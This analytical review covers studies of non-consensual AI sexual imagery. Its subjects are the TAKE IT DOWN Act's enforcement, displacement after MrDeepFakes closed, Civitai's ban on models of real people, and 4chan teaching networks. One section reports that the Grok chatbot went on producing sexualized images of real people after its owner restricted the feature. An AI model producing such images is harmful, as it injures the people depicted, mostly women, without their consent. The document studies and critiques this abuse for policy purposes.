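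Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe the link between the vote on the Act and the supplier's decision as unconfirmed. The timing is consistent with a link, and Civitai, a large repository of image models, tightened its rules in the same weeks. It is also unclear why the operators, unlike the owner of Kiwi Farms, didn't find another supplier. The new law may have made rebuilding less attractive, but the only reason the operators gave was the lost service.

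### What the Act prohibits and requires

The Congressional Research Service describes two main changes to federal law, one for people who publish intimate images and one for platforms. The criminal part covers both real images and "digital forgeries", the Act's term for synthetic ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person is identifiable and did not consent, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that whoever posted it meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence for publishing such a forgery is two years. Threatening to publish is also an offence.

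Making an image and keeping it is not an offence under the Act, so a nudify service that returns a picture only to the customer who ordered it may fall outside the criminal provisions. In its briefing *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins interprets those provisions as aimed at people who post images rather than at the platforms that carry them.

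Services that mainly carry material from their users had a year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to offer a way to request the removal of an image. They must take down the image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces this rule. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, to remind them of the deadline. Free-speech advocates object that such a short deadline invites false complaints and the removal of lawful material (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

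The day after the deadline, the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies that run nudify services that they appeared to have no removal process and risked penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In doing so, the FTC stretched a rule written for sites where users post material. It wrote in its standard letter that staff had "reason to believe" the recipient was a covered platform, but that the letter was not a formal finding. Even if a court agreed that a company was covered, the company could comply by removing particular images on request while still selling new ones. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which invites complaints about sites that miss the deadline. The FTC appears not to have sued any platform under the Act by then.

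Prosecutors have been more active. The first conviction came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had harassed at least six women and had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. In September he was sentenced to 15 years. Most of that sentence must reflect the other charges, since publishing a forgery of an adult carries a maximum of two years. Police already knew how to find offenders like him, a former partner whose victims reported him.

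Two later cases involved conduct closer to that on MrDeepFakes. In May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, prosecutors charged a man in New Jersey and another in Texas with posting albums of deepfake pornography on websites. They allege that one published at least 360 albums of about 90 women and the other about 113 albums of about 50 women, some of them private individuals. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

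In June the government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, the first web addresses it had taken under the Act. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* reports that Italian police alerted the Americans, who passed evidence to France, where police arrested a man in Nice. French investigators found that CFAKE.com had about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people and drew four million views a month, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). At the man's home they found about $64,000 in cryptocurrency, which they took to be advertising revenue. He may have earned and spent more, but the sum is small for a site of that size. If it is typical, cutting off payments would put little pressure on free galleries, and seizing their web addresses or arresting their operators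 would matter more.

These convictions and seizures all came after September 2025, when Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro stopped collecting data. They could observe how people reacted to a new law and a closed site, but not to any court sentence or the 48-hour rule.

### Building a comparison out of other pornography

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether people who shared synthetic intimate imagery stopped or went elsewhere. They chose three sites that carried it: two large sites for sexual images, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors, and 4chan, an anonymous discussion site with a board where people ask others for sexual images. On each site, most sections are for other kinds of pornography, and the vote and the closure should not have affected those sections much. They are a good comparison because they have the same outages, holidays and changes in popularity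 as the rest of the site.

The researchers counted weekly posts in every section for 48 weeks, from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025. On Websites A and B they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who posted after at least two months without posting. They could count only posts on 4chan because its users are anonymous. The vote and the closure came a week apart, too close to separate in weekly data, so the researchers treated them as one event and dated it 28 April.

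No single section of ordinary pornography behaves exactly like a section for synthetic imagery, so the researchers built a synthetic control from several. They chose the weights so that the mix followed the section of interest as closely as possible before the event. If *Y* is the number of posts in that section in week *t*, and *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on are the numbers in the comparison sections, then

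gap in week *t* = *Y* − (*w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂ + …),

where no weight *w* is negative and the weights add up to 1. The computer picks the weights that make the gaps before the event as small as it can. It then keeps them fixed, and any gap that opens up afterwards is the estimated effect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the section for synthetic imagery gets 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before an event. One comparison section gets 80, 100 and 120, and another gets 120 every week. The average of the two comparison sections is exactly 100, 110 and 120, so it can serve as the synthetic control. In the week after the event, the comparison sections get 140 and 120 posts, which makes the synthetic control 130. If the real section gets 170, the estimated effect is 40 extra posts.

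The method assumes that neither the event nor anything else affects the comparison sections, and that the match before the event is good enough to suggest it would have lasted without the event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro dropped two estimates, for contributors in two categories of Website B, because that match was poor.

Gaps also appear by chance, so the researchers used a placebo test to judge whether one was unusually large. They ran the same analysis on each comparison section as though the event had happened to it. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means that a section that used to follow its synthetic control stopped doing so. They ranked the ratios from highest to lowest, and the p-value is the section's rank divided by the number of sections. If the section for synthetic imagery ranks first out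 of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

### More posts on all three sites

| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, synthetic imagery | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, synthetic imagery | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
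| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, request board | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The increases were substantial on two of the sites relative to each section's average activity. Website A's section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole period, so an increase of 737 is about half that average. The increase was about a third of the weekly average on 4chan's request board and a little over a tenth in Website B's "AI-generated" category.

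The 4chan figure counts every post, including replies. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts and judged that 86 percent were requests for synthetic intimate imagery. Most of these requests concerned private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. A thread on the board had about 12 posts, so the extra 3,294 posts would amount to roughly 280 threads a week, perhaps 240 of them such requests.

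Website B is weaker evidence of displacement than the table suggests. Posts showed no detectable change in its "Fakes" category, which is for pictures altered to look like someone else and is the closest match to what MrDeepFakes published. The category that grew, "AI-generated", covers anything made with AI tools, including pictures of people who do not exist. Users choose the labels themselves, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that some may have switched from "Celebrities" or "Fakes" to another label, so part of the growth may be relabelling. The timing is also odd, since posts in "AI-generated" dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed steeply for a month, well after MrDeepFakes had closed.

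### Did the closure cause the increase?

Website A has the largest significant effect, but the effect began before MrDeepFakes closed. Its section for synthetic imagery started to diverge from its synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was plain by mid-April. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that people may have anticipated the law or may have been reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to assess the risk of illegal content by 16 March. When they repeated the analysis with that date as the event, the gap in posts hardly changed, at 763 a week, and the gap in contributors was 103.

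That reasonably answers one objection by showing that the increase was real and did not depend on choosing 28 April. But the increase started seven weeks before the closure, so something else must have started it. The researchers accept that they cannot separate the effects of the different laws, and describe a "policy window" in which several pressures built up together. It isn't obvious, though, why fear of a law would draw people to Website A, which the same law covered. Website A may simply have been growing.

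The contributor numbers also suggest that people displaced from MrDeepFakes in May 2025 can account for only part of the increase on Website A. Website A had an extra 111 newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks, or more than 2,500 in total, although some people may be counted twice. Only 1,880 people had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepFakes by November 2023. Uploads there had averaged about 140 a week, compared with 737 extra posts a week on Website A. These comparisons are rough because MrDeepFakes grew after 2023, people who had only watched videos there may have started posting elsewhere, and posting a picture takes much less work than making a video.

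Image generators became better and easier to use throughout 2025, which could also explain the increased posting on all three sites. Such improvements would increase posting in sections for synthetic imagery but have little effect on the rest of a pornographic site. The comparison sections cannot correct for this, because none of them was exposed to it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concede that they cannot entirely rule out other causes, but they note that Website B and 4chan showed no comparable break before the event, which is evidence against a steady technological trend as the only cause. For 4chan, though, the evidence from before the event is hard to interpret.

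4chan was offline after an incident from 14 April to 25 April, three days before the vote. The outage affected every board, so the comparison still has some value, but the boards may have recovered at different speeds. People making requests may have returned sooner than people browsing. The request board had been running below its synthetic control before the outage and overtook it within weeks of the site's return. The vote, the closure and the recovery all fell within those weeks.

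The 4chan result is also statistically weaker than it looks. Only ten boards were suitable for the placebo test, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1, and researchers usually want less than 0.05. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro marked the result as significant because it had reached the lowest possible value, but the request board would have come first one time in ten even if nothing had happened in April or May.

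Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted activity on three sites that might have received people from MrDeepFakes, but had no figures for the viewers MrDeepFakes lost. A victim is harmed by how many people see a video as well as by how many post one, and the site's videos had a median of 14,300 views each. Some of that audience surely found another site, but others may have stopped looking, as most casual users of Kiwi Farms did. The researchers argue that the increases they found are probably a lower bound on total engagement, because they counted contributors and not viewers. That holds for the three sites but not for the whole trade, since a total would have to subtract whatever engagement ended when MrDeepFakes closed.

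They also rely on a precedent from 2018, when two large sites for sex advertisements closed within weeks of Congress passing a law against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertising and visits had increased on offshore sites beyond the reach of American courts. This is a reason to expect displacement in general, but it doesn't show how much of the growth on these three sites came from displacement.

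The study suggests that neither the vote nor the closure reduced posting on the remaining sites. This is evidence against the idea that a new criminal law would deter people before anyone enforced it. It is still unknown whether the closure of MrDeepFakes reduced total abuse.

The removal rule could also affect the three sites to different degrees. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, Website A had no procedure for removing images and did not appear to honour requests, while Website B generally seemed to comply, at least after the event. 4chan published instructions for making a request, but its threads disappear within days, so a picture may be gone from the site, and saved on other people's computers, before anyone handles the complaint.

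## Civitai and the removal of models of real people

A removal request covers only pictures that already exist, and whoever made them may also have an adapter trained on the victim that can produce more. Civitai, a website where people share image models and the pictures made with them, was the main public source of such adapters for two and a half years. It opened in November 2022, three months after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that by November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month. In May 2025, under pressure from its card payment processors, Civitai banned all models and images of real people.

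### A catalogue of real people

Uploaders on Civitai tagged their models, and visitors could find models of real people under the tag "Celebrity". Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every model with this tag up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, most of them adapters, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the open image model Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

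Many of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models also carried a tag for Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Downloads were spread across many models, with the hundred most popular, 97 of which depicted women, accounting for 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total.

It is harder to tell how many of these models people used for sexual images. About 15 percent carried the tag "sexy", but only 123 carried one of the two more explicit tags that the researchers counted. Uploaders had a reason to avoid the explicit tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. In practice, that rule covered the sample pictures on a model's page but not what the model could produce once downloaded. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they counted models that could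 depict an identifiable person without consent. Some people must have downloaded the models for harmless uses, such as fan art.

The researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models built on Stable Diffusion or Flux, leaving out models with few downloads. Some came from Hugging Face, a much larger repository that hosts AI models of every kind. About 2,080 of the 15,349 models depicted an identifiable person, and 96 percent of those depicted a woman.

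| Models examined | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| … of which depict a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Built on Flux | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| … of which depict a real person | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

Civitai hosted nine in ten of the models of real people. On both sites, these models made up a much larger share of the Flux models than of the older Stable Diffusion models. By December 2024, 44 percent of the Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people.

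Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, instead used a flag in Civitai's own records that marks a model as depicting a "person of interest". They found it on 33,804 of 221,304 adapters, or 15 percent. This total is very close to the count based on uploaders' tags, but both teams used the same catalogue at almost the same time, so the agreement shows only that the tag and the flag picked out similar numbers of files. Both counts would miss unlabelled models.

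Wagner and Cetinic also estimated how many people these files depicted. They gave the cleaned-up file names to three language models to identify the person, and kept an answer only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. After merging duplicates they had 8,243 people, more than twice the roughly 3,800 in the videos on MrDeepFakes a year earlier. Acting was the most common profession among both women and men, and adult performers came second among the women. Language models can identify only people with a public record, so this method left out private individuals, who are the least able to get such material removed.

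The site's general catalogue also served people who wanted to digitally undress someone in a photograph. One of its 30 most popular adapters of any kind had a name referring to nudifying, and users had downloaded it 363,060 times.

### Few uploaders and very little money

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models, uploaded by 2,804 accounts. Half of those accounts had uploaded a single model. The other half had uploaded 96 percent of the total, an average of more than 23 each, and one account had uploaded 975.

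A few people could supply so many others because they had to make each adapter only once. Any number of Civitai users could then download it with no further work from the uploader, whereas a seller on MrDeepFakes had to make a new video for each order. Someone who has made an adapter of one person can also easily make one of another.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that repositories could slow the supply by banning the most active uploaders, but the data give this only limited support. Removing the busiest account and its uploads would have cut the catalogue by less than 3 percent, and a repository would have had to ban hundreds of accounts to remove most of it. All of the uploaders depended on Civitai for the size of their audience, so the site was a much better place to intervene.

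Uploaders' publicly visible earnings were very small. Visitors could tip them in "Buzz", a currency that Civitai sold at 1,000 to the dollar. Tips on all the celebrity models came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. From October 2023, users could also offer Buzz as a "bounty" for a model or picture they wanted, and others competed to supply it. Soon after bounties launched, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one for a private person with no significant presence online.

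Ghosh and colleagues collected all 4,847 bounties publicly listed from then until January 2025. A language model sorted them by theme, and one person checked every request that appeared to involve a real individual. There were 323 such requests, 289 of them for women. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56 percent of these. The average bounty was between $5 and $6, so the 323 requests were worth perhaps $1,700 altogether, though some buyers discussed paying extra outside the system.

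The researchers classified only 24 of the 323 requests as sexual, based on each request's example pictures and wording. That figure understates the risk because most bounties on the site were for adapters, and the person who receives an adapter can later use it to make sexual images even if the request was not sexual.

Other rewards probably mattered more than tips and bounties. Civitai had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, which Wagner and Cetinic see as an incentive to make them. It also paid uploaders a share of its revenue when others used their models to generate pictures on the site, but neither research team could count those payments. Reputation plausibly mattered, since members of the forum that Hutchings and Pastrana studied also wrote free tutorials to earn standing.

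In August 2024, Civitai prohibited bounties for depictions of real people, but users kept posting them, and some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper. The site was also supposed to put a notice on such requests saying that only non-sexual images were allowed, but the notice was missing from 14 percent of the non-sexual requests and 42 percent of the sexual ones.

The company seems to have worked harder to enforce its rules on children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for making CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed for realistic pictures of minors. Wagner and Cetinic examined the captions that uploaders had used in training, which visitors do not normally see. About 5.6 percent of the popular models with readable captions had captions containing terms that usually refer to sexualized depictions of minors.

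### What the card companies demanded

Most of the evidence for what happened next comes from Civitai's own announcements. Civitai (2025) said in October 2025 that payment processors had told it that January to remove sexual content entirely or lose the ability to take payments, and that better moderation would not have satisfied them. The company did not comply, but in the spring it banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that it also stopped uploaders from earning money on depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find.

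Despite these concessions, Civitai lost its card processor. On 20 May, the company announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would stop serving the site that Friday, but the processor left a day early, on 22 May. Civitai explained that processors had still found it "outside their comfort zone", but that it could not reverse the new rules because specialist processors, which accept riskier clients, required them before they would talk.

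On the day Civitai lost its payment processor, its *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people. The ban covered famous and private people, sexual and non-sexual content, and pictures of film characters that looked like the actor. The company said it had to make the change that week to continue its talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited the European Union's AI Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier.

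Pressure from payment companies probably explains the timing better than the new American law does. The Act punishes publishing images, and an adapter is not an image. Its removal rule was also a year from taking effect. The law may still have contributed by making payment companies more nervous about the site. Civitai had an interest in presenting the ban as forced on it by outsiders, because many of its users were angry. 404 Media, which had reported on abuse on the site since 2023, gave some of the credit to its own coverage.

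Civitai then tried other payment methods, including cryptocurrency, bank transfers and gift cards, but these replaced only part of what it had lost. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. This is a before-and-after comparison from a company that was campaigning against payment processors. Some buyers may have left because of the ban or the other new rules, and British users lost access to the site during 2025. Even so, a fall of that size fits what happened to the booter vDOS after it switched to Bitcoin.

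Card payments returned in October, but only on a separate site without sexual content, so after five months of looking, Civitai still had not found a processor that would accept its main business. On the main site, it stopped users from spending the free currency they had earned through activity to get sexual images. The spammers that Levchenko and colleagues studied could replace a lost bank within days or weeks, but Civitai was a registered company with investors and could not easily hide what it sold.

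According to Civitai, the payment companies wanted all sexual content removed, including drawings and pictures of invented people, not just images made without consent. As part of a compromise, Civitai gave up its models of real people and kept most of the rest, but it still lost its card payments. Victims benefited because Civitai thought these models were the easiest thing to give up. A repository that gave up pornography and kept its celebrity models might have satisfied its payment processor while leaving the means of abuse in place.

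The payment argument also applies to material that people give away. Like the members of Kiwi Farms, Civitai's uploaders earned almost nothing, so cutting off their tips would have had little effect. But the company that stored their files had to pay salaries and computing bills, and pressure on its income led it to delete tens of thousands of free files.

### Where the models went

If uploads continued at the December 2024 rate, the catalogue had probably grown to about 45,000 models of real people by the time of the ban. 404 Media later reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000. The company let uploaders access their own files for a short period, so many would have had time to save copies. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to hamper the making of such material significantly, "at least temporarily".

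Within weeks, many Civitai users moved their models to a rival repository, 404 Media (2025) reported. In July that site also restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, and blamed payment processors. It described the restriction as temporary, but for a while the same pressure had led both of the obvious hosts for these models to restrict them.

Hugging Face was harder to influence in this way. It was worth billions of dollars and hosted AI models for every purpose, so sexual content was a small part of its business and processors had less reason to threaten it. Also in July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models Civitai had banned, about a tenth of the number deleted. This was a large increase for Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 such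 models the previous December, although they had counted only models with a minimum number of downloads.

Hugging Face already had a stricter written rule than Civitai had before its ban. It prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, whether or not the content was sexual. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on the pages of any of the models they examined, so all the models of real people probably broke this rule. The company relied largely on other people to report violations, and a woman who did not know that a model of her existed could not report it. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the models.

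Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that Hugging Face executives had published an article the year before calling for an end to non-consensual deepfake pornography. A year later, Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, reported that researchers investigating the site had found that most of its models would generate deepfakes of people without their consent. This must refer only to the models they examined, because Hugging Face hosted more than a million models in late 2024 and only about 50,000 of them made images from text. The finding suggests that such models were still easy to get in July 2026, but it does not show how many of the 5,000 were among them.

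A repository cannot delete the copies people have saved on their own computers. By the end of 2024, the celebrity models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 each. The number of users may be smaller, because one person may have downloaded hundreds of models and never used most of them. But Wagner and Cetinic stress that people can keep these copies, share them privately or upload them elsewhere. The ban did not stop a seller who had already saved the adapters he needed. It may even have helped him, because new customers could no longer find the same files free on Civitai.

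The ban probably affected newcomers most. Before it, they could search by name, compare sample pictures and see which version was most popular. Afterwards they had to know where to look, and Wagner and Cetinic describe the models that remained on Hugging Face as obscured or fragmented. Anyone with enough pictures of a person could still train a new adapter, and 4chan users later shared more models and tools with one another. But these routes take more effort, and the vDOS and Kiwi Farms cases suggest that many casual users will not make that effort.

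No controlled study has isolated the effect of the ban, which is hard to do partly because the ban came less than four weeks after the House vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act and 17 days after MrDeepFakes announced its closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's weekly counts cover that period, and posts of synthetic imagery on the sites they studied mostly rose. This is some evidence against a large and immediate fall in the supply of images. Their study did not try to separate the ban from the other events, so it cannot show whether posts would have risen even faster if Civitai had kept its models.

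A better study would need to compare models of real people with models the ban left alone, perhaps those of invented characters, which attract similar hobbyists and depend on the same software. Counting models on Civitai would be pointless because the ban removed those of real people, so a researcher would have to track both kinds across other repositories and forums before and after May 2025. Ghosh and colleagues offer their figures as a baseline for judging later policies, but they stopped collecting data in January 2025. They leave it to future research to find out whether outside pressure changes behaviour or only the wording of the rules.

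### Grok, a model its owner could still change

xAI kept control of Grok, the chatbot that X users asked to sexualize photographs in the winter of 2025–26, so it could change how Grok responded to everyone at once. A repository cannot change an adapter that people have already downloaded. xAI limited image editing on X to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and restricted it again on 14 January.

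Grok was still making sexualized images of real people after the second restriction. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations with the chatbot from 19 February to 27 March, starting five weeks after that restriction. They repeatedly collected its latest replies at random times, which yielded about 2 million conversations. Of these, 51,477 contained an image made by Grok, and the researchers could still retrieve the images in 50,041. A language model that can also read images flagged 2,643 conversations in which the user seemed to have requested and received sexualized imagery of a real person. One researcher checked each of these by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the conversations with retrievable images.

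In 57 of those cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, which may mean they consented. Without those cases, the figure is 2.94 percent. It may be too low, because the researchers had to exclude 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, and X may have removed some of those for breaking its rules. The daily share varied but never fell to zero, and on one day it was slightly above 6 percent. Whatever xAI changed in January, users could still get such images from Grok in public more than two months later.

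These figures are not enough to work out how much the restrictions reduced the number of requests. For the period before the restrictions, Fontana and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok had generated millions of sexualized images of real people within weeks of the editing feature's launch in December. That estimate is a total number of images, whereas the later study measured a share of sampled conversations, and the researchers did not know what proportion of all Grok's conversations they had captured. The total could have fallen a great deal while the share stayed at 3 percent, if restricting the feature to subscribers had also put off people who wanted ordinary pictures. Measuring the effect would require the same count from before 9 January, or X's own records.

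A narrower criticism of the first restriction comes from an audit of 43 incidents, which Fontana and colleagues also cite. According to the audit, putting the feature behind a subscription made the company money without addressing the risk. But a subscription also gives the company a payment record, which could deter some users who want to stay anonymous.

Fontana and colleagues also found that 81 percent of targets were women or people the researchers perceived as feminine. A language model classified about 23 percent of targets as private individuals, but it agreed with human judges about a target's public role only 52 percent of the time, so that figure is very unreliable. This makes it hard to compare Grok with Civitai, where most of the identifiable targets were public figures. Grok users needed only a photograph, often one already posted on X, and did not have to find or train an adapter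 of the person, so private people should have been easier to target.

A closed service also leaves evidence that a downloaded model does not. Nobody can count the pictures that people made at home with Civitai's adapters, but on X researchers could see both the request and the result, and the European Commission could open a formal investigation of a single company. The 1,526 confirmed cases on X came from 839 accounts, and 170 repeat users were responsible for 56 percent of the cases. Nine accounts produced a fifth of all the cases, and X could have suspended all nine.

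## 4chan and Reddit: free tools, teaching and referral links

After Civitai's ban, some people who wanted an adapter of a particular person asked for one on 4chan. Users there make synthetic intimate imagery for strangers, share adapters and teach newcomers, mostly for free. Reddit users do less of this and advertise more, because many nudify services give them free credits for bringing in customers. The free help and referrals benefit the paid trade if they create new producers or send buyers to the services.

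In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied 4chan and Reddit from 9 June to 21 November 2025. On 4chan, they collected 282,154 comments from one long-running discussion on a general board, which users restarted whenever it reached the maximum length. On Reddit, they collected 78,308 posts and comments from six communities devoted to sexual AI content. They read only the text and did not view the images.

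Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand, recording what each comment did and which tools it mentioned. They then labelled the rest with a classifier and a list of keywords. A comment could have several labels. Most comments were chat. About 29 percent came from people who posted images or supplied them on request, whom Medeiros and colleagues treat as producers. Only 1.3 percent came from teachers, who shared tools and explained how to use them.

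To check the labels, the researchers compared them with their own judgement on 200 more comments. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the software's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The score was 0.92 for tools and 0.85 for roles such as teacher, but only 0.68 for actions such as requesting or sharing. A score of 0.68 could mean that 90 percent of the labels are right but the software misses 45 percent of the cases, or that it finds 90 percent of the cases but 45 percent of its labels are wrong. Medeiros and colleagues say that most errors were missed cases, so their counts are probably too low. The teacher label is harder to trust than its score suggests, because 200 comments chosen at random would include only two or three by teachers.

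### How often strangers answer a request

Medeiros and colleagues found 17,702 requests for images on 4chan, and only 62 of them (0.4 percent) received a reply that supplied one. They suggest that this unmet demand pushes people to learn to make images or to pay a nudify service.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found a much higher rate on another part of 4chan, the request board where Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had measured an increase after MrDeepFakes closed. The researchers, from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, collected 41 days of posts and did analyse the images.

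| | Medeiros and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Part of 4chan | One recurring discussion on a general board | The board for adult requests |
| Period | 9 June to 21 November 2025 | 27 January to 8 March 2026 |
| Posts | 282,154 | 80,366 |
| Requests for images | 17,702 | 16,876 |
| Requests with an answer | 62 (0.4%) | 3,814 (22.6%) |
| What counted as an answer | A direct reply that supplied an image or a tool | A sexual image or video of the same person in the same thread |

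Some of the gap must come from differences between the boards, since people go to a request board to make and answer requests. Differences in how the studies defined an answer probably account for more of it. Medeiros and colleagues could count an answer only if the producer had replied directly to the request and the software had classified the reply as sharing something. Their classifier labelled 3,625 comments as responses to requests, but they counted only 983 requests of any kind as fulfilled, so they may well have missed some answers. Cui and colleagues used face-recognition software to look for the requested person anywhere in the thread. This could miss an answer in which the face was unclear, but it could also count an image posted before the request.

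The 0.4 percent is therefore likely to be too low, but even by the generous measure, more than three-quarters of requests went unanswered. Neither study tracked whether unsuccessful requesters learned to make images, paid a service or gave up. The 4chan regulars do not seem keen to use nudify services. About 90 percent of reactions to a shared adapter were favourable, while 30 percent of reactions to links to commercial services were negative. Three-quarters of the requests for tools were for ones people could use to make images themselves.

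### Do teachers create producers?

More than 95 percent of the 4chan comments had no username, so Medeiros and colleagues could follow only 391 people over time, across 12,069 comments. Of these people, 172 posted images, and 71 of them had done something else first, usually chatting. Forty of the 71 (56 percent) had interacted with a teacher before they posted their first image. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that teachers help turn onlookers into producers, and that acting against teachers might deter more abuse than removing images.

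The figures do not establish this, because the paper does not report what share of the other 219 named users, who never posted an image, had also dealt with a teacher. If that share was also 56 percent, contact with a teacher would not predict whether a user posted images. Even if it was much lower, the teachers may not have caused the change, since someone who has already decided to make images has the most reason to ask for help.

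It is also uncertain whether all 71 were new producers. Medeiros and colleagues assume that people who were already making images before 9 June would show up as producers from their first comment. But about 86 percent of all comments were labelled as chat, so an experienced producer could easily have chatted first and been counted as a new one. Some people may also have talked to a teacher before data collection began, which would make the 56 percent too low.

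Teaching may still matter. Cui and colleagues found that 17 of the 61 most active named producers on the request board gave practical advice. Their incentive appears to be mostly status. Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, examined 7,616 posts on 4chan, found by searching for words such as "nudify". Users addressed producers as "wizards" or "wiz" 777 times, and some openly offered praise in exchange for images.

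Teachers are an attractive intervention point because each can help many people, and the named ones are few. The ten named users who drew the most replies wrote about 290 of the 361 teaching comments posted under a name. But about 90 percent of teaching comments were anonymous, and researchers cannot tell how many people wrote them. 4chan is better placed to know because it logs users' IP addresses, though it seems to have made little use of them against producers. One user complained that moderators were banning people who reported a well-known producer instead of banning the producer.

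Regulatory action on 4chan has been slow. According to Oehmig, the site has apparently not appointed the legal representative that European Union law requires, so it is unclear which national regulator should act. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom was investigating the site for failing to assess the risk of illegal content, among other things, and the full outcome was still pending in May 2026.

Guides may be easier to remove than the users who teach others. Users linked to the same guides each time they restarted the discussion, and these were on ordinary text-hosting sites outside 4chan. Many had disappeared by the time Medeiros and colleagues submitted their paper. They did not measure whether fewer people learned to make images as a result, and copies may have reappeared elsewhere.

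Criminal law currently does little about teaching. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover it, and Medeiros and colleagues propose extending liability to requesters, teachers and tool developers. A law against teaching would have to separate instructions for abuse from ordinary instruction, which may be difficult. For example, Cui and colleagues found links to two complete guides on the request board, and one was a general tutorial for a video model that was not about nudifying anyone.

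### What moved to 4chan after Civitai's ban

Mentions of tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that this may be displacement caused by Civitai's ban in May. Their data begin 18 days after the ban, so they have no baseline. The June data also cover only 22 days, so July's total would be about 40 percent higher than June's even if the daily number of mentions had not changed.

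Given the delay of more than a month, the rise may also have had other causes, such as the school holidays or a new open model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that Flux caused a rise on Civitai in 2024. Comparing mentions of adapters of real people with mentions of other adapters, starting well before the ban, would help to separate these explanations.

A rise in mentions might even reflect scarcity, because the count includes people asking for missing adapters as well as people sharing them. In July, one user wrote that since Civitai's ban people had to make new private adapters of celebrities, and that he could not find adapters of two women he wanted. His comment is evidence that some activity had moved, but also that the ban had made adapters harder to get.

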